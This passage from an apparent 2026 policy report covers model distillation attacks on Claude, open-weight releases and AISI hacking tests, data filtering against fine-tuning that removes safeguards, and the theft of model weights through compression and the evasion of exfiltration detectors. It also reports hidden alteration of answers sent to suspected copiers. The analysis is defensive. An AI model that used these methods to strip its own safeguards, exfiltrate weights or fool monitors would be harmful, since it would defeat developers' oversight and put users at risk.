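The order shut out many people the government had no reason to fear. Allies lost tools they were using to defend their own networks, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and European officials complained about depending on decisions in Washington. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the Trump administration, mocked the policy of selling advanced chips to China while barring Britons from the best American models. The order also covered foreign researchers at Anthropic whom the company might have needed to fix the flaw.

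Nationality is also very hard for an AI company to check. Sign-up forms don't ask for it, and many people never sign up. They use a model through an employer's software, which sends requests automatically, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains. To exclude foreigners, Anthropic would have needed every business customer to check its staff and contractors. Even then, an American could have forwarded the model's answers to someone abroad.

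Lutnick's letter of June 26 largely gave up on sorting individual users by nationality and instead approved a list of organisations, including their foreign employees. Such a list is far easier to enforce, because a developer can vet a few hundred organisations and make each one responsible for its own users. But it favours large, established institutions over the small hospitals and volunteer programmers who may need help most. It is also only as secure as the organisations on it and their suppliers, as the forum users showed in April when they gained access to Mythos Preview on its first day.

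## Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, requires only ordinary access to a hosted model. The copier keeps some of that model's ability even if the developer later closes their account.

### How distillation works

The copier starts with its own model (the student), which it has already trained on ordinary text. It chooses prompts for the skills it wants, such as fixing faulty code, sends them to the stronger model (the teacher) and stores the answers. It usually checks the answers, for instance by running the code, and throws out the bad ones. It then trains the student to give the remaining answers to the same prompts.

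A language model writes by assigning a probability to every token that could come next. If the copier can see all the teacher's probabilities, it adjusts the student to minimise

loss = −Σₜ Σᵥ p_teacher(v) · log p_student(v)

where *t* runs over the positions in an answer and *v* over every token that could come next at that position, given the text so far. If the copier has only the teacher's text, it minimises

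loss = −Σₜ log p_student(yₜ)

where yₜ is the token the teacher actually wrote at position *t*. Suppose the teacher gives one next word a 70 percent chance and another 20 percent. With full probabilities, the student can learn both figures from a single example. With text alone it sees only the chosen word and needs many examples to learn the odds. Commercial services generally don't return full probabilities, so outside copiers mostly learn from text.

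The copier usually improves the student further through reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts tasks, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The teacher can also create tasks or grade attempts. Because the student now learns from its own attempts, it can eventually surpass the teacher at some tasks.

### Ordinary uses and the American accusations

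Most distillation is ordinary and lawful. Developers distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* points out that companies and open-source groups also distil other developers' models in legitimate research. Disputes are mostly about how a copier obtained the answers. Variant's *License to Distill* distinguishes people who use a valid account in good faith from those whom the developer has banned. Anthropic complains that Chinese companies broke its terms of service and used false accounts to get around its ban on sales to China. Copyright probably gives developers little help, because the US Copyright Office considers text written entirely by AI unprotected.

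On February 23, 2026, Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had exchanged more than 16 million prompts and answers with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of these. Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses and from data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

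In an April 23 memo to federal agencies, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy models this way, Defense One (2026) reported. He promised to work with American companies against these campaigns.

In September Anthropic reported far larger numbers. According to ThePrint, it attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. It also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding their customers' conversations to Claude and training on the replies. Some of those conversations contained sensitive information, so the practice may also have harmed customers who thought they were using a Chinese chatbot.

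On September 8, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory alleging that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since late 2024. The agencies wrote that these campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy for developing AI. They thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, but SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies gave no direct evidence that the government had directed them.

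Some of the advisory's details are weaker than they look. The agencies link DeepSeek's campaign to its V3 and R1 models and list Claude 3.7 and GPT-5 among the teacher models. But DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before Claude 3.7 or GPT-5 existed, so those two could have contributed only to later versions. The agencies also allege that Moonshot used Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5 for the second half of June, so the public had access to it for only about 18 days before Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16. That is enough time to collect data for the last stages of training, but not to build a model from the beginning.

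China's Ministry of Commerce similarly argued in July that Chinese and American models come out too close together for the accusations to be credible. The timing is a fair objection to the claim that Kimi K3 is mainly a copy of Fable 5. It is a much weaker objection to the wider charge, because the agencies accuse Moonshot of distilling 18 American models over at least a year.

In September the ministry said the allegations had "neither a factual nor a legal basis", in Sinocism's translation. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), it called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use and added that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry is right about the technique, but its argument doesn't address the alleged fake accounts. Outsiders can't easily check that allegation,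 because Anthropic's attributions depend on private account data.

### How much ability a copier gains

The reported volumes are tiny compared with the text used for pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, but large compared with what later stages need. Nobody has published the average length of these exchanges, so the table uses an assumed length of 2,000 tokens each. It also compares the number of exchanges with the roughly 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used in a distillation experiment of its own.

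| Developer and date of disclosure | Exchanges with Claude | Tokens, at 2,000 each | Multiple of DeepSeek's 800,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February | 150,000 | 0.3 billion | 0.2 |
| Moonshot, February | 3.4 million | 7 billion | 4 |
| MiniMax, February | 13 million | 26 billion | 16 |
| Moonshot, September | 23 million | 46 billion | 29 |
| Alibaba, September | 151 million | 302 billion | 189 |

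The September figure for Moonshot comes from *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion, so even Alibaba's 302 billion tokens would be less than 1 percent of the text it usually trains a model on. A Chinese developer therefore still has to supply its model's broad knowledge itself. Claude's answers can train the model to use that knowledge, and Anthropic reports that the copiers concentrated on reasoning, coding and the use of software tools.

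Experiments suggest that this later training can greatly improve a model. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters (the learned numbers in its weights) on the 800,000 examples it had produced with its much larger R1 model. The Qwen model then solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics contest, compared with 79.8 percent for R1. When DeepSeek gave a Qwen model of the same size a long course of reinforcement learning without R1's answers, that model solved only 47 percent. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, Muennighoff, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained another Qwen model of that size on just 1,000 worked answers from a Google model, which raised its score on the same contest from 27 to 50 percent.

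A student may also learn methods it did not have before. Yue, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* by giving models many attempts at each problem. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original models on the first attempt, but the original models solved more problems when given many. A distilled model did better than the model it started from in both cases. Distillation apparently added new methods, while reinforcement learning made existing ones more reliable.

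Other studies have found limits to copying. Gudibande, Wallace, Snell and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. The copies impressed human raters because they had picked up ChatGPT's confident style, but they barely improved on tasks that their training examples did not cover. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that models with 3 billion parameters or fewer often learned better from short, simple reasoning than from a strong model's long reasoning. A student model apparently needs considerable ability of its own to benefit from the strongest teachers. These results are only a rough guide to what Moonshot or Alibaba could gain, because all these experiments used students far smaller than today's leading Chinese models, and contest problems are much shorter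 than a network intrusion or a large software project.

Kratsios wrote in the White House's April memo that the copies "do not replicate the full performance of the original", although they can seem comparable on selected benchmarks and cost much less. He wants action against distillation and so has little reason to understate its effects, which makes the concession more credible, but he may also have wanted to reassure people that American products remain better. His assessment also fits the earlier finding that open-weight models trail further on benchmarks with private questions than on public ones. The agencies' claim that distillation is the "core" of Chinese strategy can still be true if it means that distillation saves these companies the most expensive experiments, but it doesn't follow that they couldn't build strong models without it.

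Chip controls do little to limit the copying itself. Anthropic argues that they do, because extraction on a large scale requires advanced chips. But Anthropic's own servers and those of its cloud partners compute Claude's answers, so the copier needs chips only for training. The number of operations for one pass through the data is roughly

6 × parameters used per token × tokens

Moonshot's Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion parameters per token. Training such a model with one pass over 32 billion tokens (16 million exchanges at 2,000 tokens each) would take about 6 × 10²¹ operations, which a few hundred H100s could complete in a day. Chips matter much more for the pre-training before this step and the reinforcement learning after it.

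Copying probably transfers general skills that could be used for harm more readily than specific harmful instructions. Claude refuses many requests about weapons and hacking, so a copier will collect few direct answers to them. But someone who wants to break into networks benefits from a model that writes good code and can carry out a long plan, and those are the skills the copiers are accused of targeting. The student model also lacks Claude's classifiers, which are separate systems that Anthropic runs. The student's developer would have to build its own safeguards, and users could remove or ignore those safeguards if the developer published the model's weights.

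### Defences and their cost to honest customers

Identity checks make it harder to open large numbers of accounts. Anthropic has tightened these checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because fraudsters had exploited these routes most. Students, independent researchers and small companies therefore bear much of the burden, although few of them are involved in distillation.

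Developers also look for coordinated use, such as tens of thousands of similar requests for help with data analysis from hundreds of accounts, because they can't identify copying from a single request. Anthropic uses classifiers to find such patterns, and the American agencies recommend comparing the timing and behaviour of accounts and checking new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits. But a business starting a large project or a researcher running a benchmark may use a model in much the same way.

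A third defence is to hide the model's reasoning, which copiers want because it shows a student model how to reach an answer. Anthropic returns Claude's reasoning to developers in encrypted form, and they send it back with their next request so that Claude can continue from it. Before accepting the reasoning, the system checks that the earlier conversation is unchanged. This check began with accounts opened from August 31, 2026, and Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that it now applies to every developer account that uses Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. Honest developers often change earlier parts of a conversation, for instance to shorten a long one, and some have had to rewrite their software. They can have Claude continue without the old reasoning, but it may then produce many more tokens, which they pay for.

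Altering the answers has caused the most controversy. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it secretly changed the model's responses to requests that looked like distillation. According to WinBuzzer (2026), researchers objected that hidden changes could distort their evaluations. Anthropic apologised and began openly passing such requests to its older model, Opus 4.8. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), it said it had chosen hidden safeguards because it could target them more narrowly and release the model sooner, and called this "the wrong tradeoff". Visible safeguards take longer to build because people can test them for weaknesses, and they may block more legitimate requests.

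Three months later, the American agencies recommended much the same secret approach. They advised companies to give suspected copiers shallower reasoning or otherwise altered answers without telling them, because a copier who knew about the change could respond to it. They also advised companies to inform legitimate safety researchers and outside evaluators. But The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that a customer wrongly suspected of copying would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. A hospital or a software company could act on those answers. Openly refusing a request or openly passing it to a weaker model is safer for such customers, even if it gives copiers more information.

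No single company can see all of a campaign that uses several providers, so Anthropic shares technical warning signs with other AI developers, cloud companies and the authorities. The American agencies want more of this sharing, but SecureWorld notes that they did not propose who should organise it or what legal protection the companies would need. Sharing could also let a mistaken suspicion follow a customer from one provider to the next.

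Another option is to punish the copiers. In April a House committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had not put any company on the Entity List for distillation. China has threatened countermeasures if the government lists any.

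The best evidence that the defences cause any delay comes from anonymous sources in a Reuters report, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), carried by The Business Times. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date, partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective. It then hoped to release the model by the end of the year, so the delay from all causes might have been only a month or two. One source said that the new limits on renting compute could push the release into early 2027 or later. Moonshot thought that losing all its foreign compute could double the time between its major models from six months to a year, a much longer delay than anyone attributes to the distillation defences.

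Copiers can also switch to another company's models. As OpenAI's and Anthropic's models became harder to copy, Moonshot reportedly began distilling models from Google and Meta. One company's defences may therefore mostly send copiers to its competitors, unless those competitors have clearly worse models or adopt similar defences.

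## Publishing model weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives the whole model to anyone who wants it, and cannot take it back. Distilling a hosted model, by comparison, takes huge numbers of prompts and copies only part of its ability. Cheung and Wang note in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that people copy, modify and pass on published weights, and that neither the developer nor a regulator can see where they go.

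Publishing a model's weights permanently ends the controls that depend on the developer hosting it. As AISI points out, the developer also can no longer repair safeguards when someone finds a weakness. The only safeguards left are those the developer has trained into the weights, mainly a tendency to refuse harmful requests.

Users can train that tendency away by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further, on examples that bring back the unwanted behaviour. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that this undoes existing protections within several hundred steps or fewer, where each step adjusts the weights once on a small batch of text. A likely explanation, which they quote from earlier research, is that fine-tuning rarely changes what a model can do and mostly adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that stay intact.

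Downloading a model is easier than running it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, far more than a home computer's memory. Hardware to run the most capable models at full capacity can cost millions of dollars, according to *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026). But users don't need to own the hardware, because outside companies host open-weight models and sell access to them.

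### What users gain

An organisation that runs a model on its own computers sends no data to the developer. A hospital can use it on patient records, and a government can run it offline on classified files. The organisation can also adapt the model to its own work, and nobody else can change its copy or withdraw it overnight, as Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. Cheung and Wang recount a similar argument from Chinese legal scholars, that a closed model from a Chinese company would keep data in the country and let officials inspect the system, but the company could still cut off a user.

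Some safety research requires the weights, including part of AISI's own work on how models function internally. The study by O'Brien and colleagues also needed them, because researchers outside a company can test whether safeguards survive retraining only if they have a model to retrain.

Open release also increases competition. AISI paired closed models with open-weight ones and compared their costs on hacking tasks that both solved every time. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and the older Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Open release also lets developers build on large models they couldn't afford to train. Singapore's national AI programme based a model on Alibaba's Qwen, which has more than 100,000 derivatives on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

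Published weights make users only partly independent of a provider, however. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) argues that Chinese companies give away weights to sell the products around them, and so create a new dependency. A user can keep an old model indefinitely but relies on the developer to publish the next one. Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only as a hosted service, then resumed publishing its top models with Qwen 3.8.

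### Kimi K3.1 Pro against Claude Mythos 5

In December 2026, AISI compared the leading examples of publishing weights and restricting access in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos 5 to selected organisations since June because of its hacking ability. Mythos 5 was no longer Anthropic's best model, but AISI used it to represent the frontier of closed models in June.

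Faisal (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that Kimi and Mythos 5 each tried to break into three simulated company networks. Both models used the same agent software and standard hacking tools, without internet access. AISI turned off Mythos 5's safeguards and used Kimi as Moonshot supplies it. None of the networks had staff defending it. The first, Doing Life, represented a small company with basic protections, such as antivirus software on every machine.

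| Network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | 3 full attacks in 10 attempts | 2 full attacks in 10 attempts |
| Harder version of Doing Life | 1 full attack | Came close, none completed |
| Zero Energy, the hardest | None completed | None completed |

Ten attempts are too few to say which model is better. A model that succeeded three times could plausibly have a true success rate of 7 to 65 percent, and one that succeeded twice could have a rate of 3 to 56 percent. The results are consistent with AISI's description of the models as comparable, but also with a considerable gap between them. Newer closed models are clearly ahead, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have both completed Zero Energy.

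Martin reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) that a successful attack by Kimi cost about $42. If that figure excludes failed attempts, and those cost as much, each success on the first network cost about $140 on average, which is still trivial for a criminal. Kimi refused none of the tasks, so AISI did not have to jailbreak or retrain it, and an attacker would not have needed to know how to remove safeguards.

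The test provides much less evidence about well-defended organisations. AISI cautions that success on these networks doesn't necessarily mean a model could break into such an organisation. Real security staff might notice the intrusion and disconnect the affected machines. The results are therefore more worrying for a small firm with antivirus software and no security team than for a large bank.

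In July, CAISI published results for Kimi K3, the model from which Moonshot developed K3.1 Pro. In 41 attempts to write an exploit, K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best models did so in 20 of 41 on average. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro about three months later. The tests of the two models differ, so they can't measure the gain exactly, but they show how quickly further training can improve an open-weight developer's models.

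### Filtering the training data

Moonshot tried to make K3.1 Pro worse at hacking before releasing it. The company noticed that the model's hacking ability rose steadily during the later stages of training. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both but kept ordinary coding tasks.

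Moonshot then tested whether the model could exploit recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the released model solved 81.0 percent of the tasks, a version without the filtering solved 90.5 percent, and K3 had solved 33.3 percent. The filtering doubled the failure rate, but K3.1 Pro kept about five-sixths of the unfiltered version's improvement over K3. This is unsurprising, because a model that understands code well enough to repair it can also find weaknesses in it. Moonshot started from K3, which had already finished its main training, so the results don't show what filtering from the beginning would achieve.

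Filtering should work better for specialised facts, which a model can't easily work out from other material. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with weapons-related biology. A program searched every training document for blocklisted terms, such as "pathogen", and kept the documents with fewer than two, which were about 91 percent of the total. The stricter version of the filter discarded the rest. In the other version, a small language model reviewed some of the rest and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computing as training.

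The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering. The filtered models scored much lower on tests of the dangerous topics and did as well as the unfiltered models on unrelated tests. They also resisted fine-tuning on biothreat-related text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best existing methods, which alter a model after its main training.

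In absolute terms, 300 million tokens is not much. Under the formula for training operations given earlier, fine-tuning a 6.9-billion-parameter model on them takes

6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

One H100 running at 40 percent of its rated speed would finish the attack in about nine hours. The attack uses about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training. If the same proportion held for a model that cost $100 million to train, the attack would cost about $55,000. Nobody knows whether it does, but the calculation suggests that filtering could deter amateurs but would hardly slow an intelligence service. An attacker also has to collect the right text.

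The study also found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone pastes into the prompt or that the model finds with a search tool. Circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, helped against this. But no defence the team tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents. The models were small, and the team measured their knowledge with harmless questions on related biology, so the study can't show how much filtering would hinder someone making a real weapon.

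Later work tries to make the missing knowledge harder to restore. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical text out of the training data, then used some of it to push the model in the opposite direction. Training normally changes the weights *w* to reduce the model's prediction errors. Their method alternates that with steps that increase its errors on the unwanted text. In simplified form:

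normal step: w ← w − η∇L_keep(w)

suppression step: w ← w + λ∇L_block(w)

L_keep and L_block measure the errors on wanted and unwanted text, ∇ gives the direction in which those errors grow fastest, and η and λ set the size of each step. With suppression, fine-tuning a one-billion-parameter model until it matched an unfiltered model's medical knowledge took more than 20 times as many tokens as it did after filtering alone. Suppression can also make a model worse at text it is supposed to learn, though this trade-off improved as models got larger. The one-billion-parameter model was still thousands of times smaller than Kimi K3.

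*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) applies filtering to models that work with proteins instead of ordinary text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting them but no worse elsewhere. The paper describes filtering as the most durable safeguard so far, but describes protecting open-weight models as an unsolved problem.

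### What a release adds

Since no safeguard is reliable, a developer or regulator has to judge whether a release would do enough harm to justify withholding it. The marginal-risk test puts the incremental-risk question from the Fable 5 dispute in terms of expected harm:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

The second term is never zero, because attackers already have other models, ordinary hacking tools and published knowledge. Moonshot applied a version of this test. It aims not to publish weights that would extend the frontier of cyber ability, and it argued that K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been publicly available for at least three months.

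The comparison with closed models is too lenient, because Mythos 5 is of little use to a criminal who can't get an account. The release should instead be compared with the best model that person can use, which is usually another open-weight model. On Moonshot's own benchmark, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent, higher than K3.1 Pro. But in AISI's tests on simulated networks, K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5. Whether the release added something important or nothing at all depends on which test better represents real attacks.

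The test can also approve a long series of small increases in risk that add up to a large one. If two developers take turns publishing models slightly better than each other's latest, each can truthfully say that its own release adds little. A regulator could avoid this by comparing each release with what was available at a fixed date, but then the first developer to pass the limit would be stopped while slightly weaker rival models stayed online. The calculation should also include benefits. Moonshot argues that an open model lets more organisations check their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review.

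Real-world harm would be better evidence than benchmarks. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in autumn 2026 that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos Preview in April. He thought the open-weight GLM-5.3 had since reached the same level, and he saw little public sign of serious harm more than a month after its release.

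A wave of announcements of critical software flaws, known as "Black October", followed, including some in the programming language PHP and the coding platform GitLab. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), published on October 30, Lambert largely stood by the argument but was "nervous about it" and doubted that "fine" had been the right word. Lambert now expected an expensive change in how software companies work, and gave more credit to AI safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability. But Lambert had only seen technology companies having to work much harder, not public infrastructure failing.

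Lambert also pointed out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from the computer of anyone who opened it in Firefox. A criminal would still have to get people to visit the page.

The events of October are weak evidence about open-weight models. Researchers found the PHP flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). The quiet weeks before October are also weak evidence, because criminals need time to make use of a new tool and victims may not notice a break-in for months. If AISI is right that K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, Lambert wrote before his argument could be properly tested, because Moonshot had not yet published the weights.

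### Restriction when the leading open developers are Chinese

Someone who needs published weights can use the first suitable model released in any country. A ban in one country therefore delays that person only if that country's developers would have published first. Suppose an American company would release a dangerous model in June and a Chinese company would release a similar one in August. An American ban would delay access by two months. If the Chinese company would have released its model first, the ban would not delay access at all.

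Because Chinese models lead, an American ban on open release would mostly affect Americans. Researchers and businesses would lose domestic models and might turn to Chinese ones. Just Security argues that export controls may buy time but are unlikely to succeed once developers on every continent publish and adapt models.

The US government could target the Chinese models instead. In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table", according to Lawfare. By late that month, officials and commentators were discussing bans based on a model's country of origin. A ban on using Chinese weights could keep them out of American companies and government agencies, but it would do little to stop hackers, who can get the files elsewhere and are already breaking the law. Cheung and Wang add that the US has no legal way to control weights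 that are already public.

A restriction by Beijing would have more effect. Webster is confident that the Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing weights, and infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. The companies also have commercial reasons to publish. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling K3 because it had too little computing power, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Once the weights were public, other companies could serve those customers. A manager at Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, said that American customers would not accept a Chinese hosted service, so the company had to publish its weights to enter that market.

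Officials have sent mixed signals about how long this will last. In a speech in July, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness", and also for greater awareness of risks and for keeping AI secure and controllable. The same month, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models. At a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May, the law professor Chen Bing had proposed three tiers:

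- Developers of basic models would only have to register them.
- Frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls.
- Developers would generally not publish technology central to national security.

State media have since explained the idea to the public, but it is not law.

On October 16 the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate or alter malware, and restrict tools that use AI to find software flaws, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). But it exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for other open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Models already online could therefore keep circulating.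 The simplified licensing suggests that a company might need permission to publish a new model in a controlled category, which would let Beijing stop a particular release without banning open models in general. Moonshot announced its filtering of K3.1 Pro a week after the draft appeared, though nothing public shows that the draft led to the filtering.

Analysts disagree about what would make Beijing act. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego told Shen (2026) that China might come to see models as capable as Mythos as too dangerous to release. Webster thinks officials will intervene only if a risk outweighs the economic and diplomatic benefits and they see no other way to reduce it. They might respond to a biological threat, for instance, by requiring companies to filter training data. China has also long been vulnerable to foreign hackers, so a model that is better at hacking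 may not make officials feel much more threatened.

In an interview with Cheung and Wang, a senior engineer at Zhipu gave another reason not to worry. Few people have the computing power to run China's largest models on a scale that would threaten its national security, and the one country that does, the United States, already has better models. This marginal-risk argument applies only to large-scale threats to China. It does not cover a criminal who rents enough computing power for a single attack, and AISI's result of $42 per success suggests that such attacks are cheap.

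Waiting is also less risky for Beijing than for Washington. Chinese experts told Webster that if advanced AI causes a new kind of disaster, American developers will probably encounter it first, because their models are ahead. Officials may therefore expect to have time to block the next Chinese release. They would be too late if no one noticed a dangerous ability until after a Chinese company had published the model's weights.

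## Protecting model weights and research secrets from theft

Someone who steals a closed model's weights can do whatever they could have done if the weights had been openly released, including removing the safeguards. The developer may not notice the theft, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

Model weights are hard to guard because they are very expensive to produce, fit in one compact file, and are needed by many people and machines. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The developer has to load copies of the weights onto the machines that answer customers, and its researchers need to fine-tune the model and study how it works. RAND considers five settings where a developer must protect the weights: training, research, internal use, the public service, and copies that another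 organisation runs on its own premises. Each setting has its own staff, software and suppliers, and a thief needs to find a weakness in only one of them.

### Size as a defence

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte. A thief could copy it in about 2.2 hours over a connection that carries 1 gigabit a second. If the hardware lets only 10 gigabytes a day leave the data centre, the same theft takes at least 100 days. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the principle behind such caps, which is that nobody can steal more data than leaves the data centre. A cap therefore limits theft even if the defender doesn't know how the thief got in.

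The value of a 100-day delay depends on how long open-weight models take to catch up. If they trail by four months, a thief who starts copying a model on the day of its release finishes only about three weeks before anyone can download something similar. The lag is probably longer after a breakthrough, so the thief would gain more.

Thieves can shorten the delay by compressing the weights first. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, model the effect roughly as follows:

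days needed = S / (c × r)

chance of success = (1 − p)^(days needed)

Here *S* is the size of the model, *c* the factor by which the thief shrinks it, *r* the amount of data the thief can get out each day, and *p* the daily chance of detection. Ordinary compression has to leave a model fast enough to use, but a thief can accept much more damage and repair the model later with some extra training. The team compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per parameter and then retrained it on about 0.01 percent as much text as its developer had used. Its accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell by only 1.6 percent.

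The same compression would shrink the trillion-parameter model to 144 gigabytes and cut the time needed to steal it from 100 days to about 14. With a 2 percent daily chance of detection, the thief's chance of finishing undetected would rise from 13 to 75 percent. To make the theft take 100 days again, the defender would have to lower the cap to about 1.4 gigabytes a day. These figures assume that a huge model compresses as well as a tiny one. Brown and colleagues suspect that larger models compress even better, but they infer this from how closely the compressed weights match the originals and did not test what a large restored model can do.

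A company with many customers can't set its cap that low, because such companies often send out hundreds of gigabytes a day. It can compress its answers, though. Text compresses much more than weights do, so the company can then tighten the cap without cutting customers off. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also suggests keeping the strongest model behind the strictest cap, where it would answer only brief questions from a weaker model that writes the full reply.

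Another remedy is to check the model's answers, since a thief who controls a server could hide stolen data in the choice of words. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes repeating the work on a second, trusted server. A model picks its words partly at random, but a recorded starting number, or seed, makes the choices repeatable, so the trusted server can work out which word should have come next. Tiny rounding differences still cause occasional mismatches between servers that haven't been tampered with, and a thief could hide some data among them. For one model with 30 billion parameters, the team reduced the share of traffic that could carry stolen data to less than 0.5 percent. If a provider sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day, stealing a 1-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of one.

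Checking every answer might add 10 to 33 percent to the computing power needed to write the answers, because a model typically processes existing text three to ten times as fast as it writes new text. Checking only a sample would add less.

False alarms are a bigger problem. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found that between 41 and 87 percent of honest responses, depending on the model, contained at least one mismatch. They tested a version of Rinberg and colleagues' method that raised an alarm at the first "dangerous" word. It flagged nearly every stream of honest traffic and completely missed the simpler of the paper's two attacks. Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to combine evidence over time, so this tested just one way to use their method.

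The newer detector adds up weak evidence from many responses. It starts with a score of 1 and multiplies the score after each response by

1 + λ(A − q)

*A* is 1 if the response contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest responses contain one, and λ sets how strongly each response counts. On honest traffic the score doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200. Adding another 1 in 200 for the chance of a bad estimate of *q* brings the risk of any false alarm to at most 1 percent, however long the detector runs. This guarantee holds only while honest traffic resembles the traffic used to estimate *q*, so a new model or a different mix of customers may require a new estimate.

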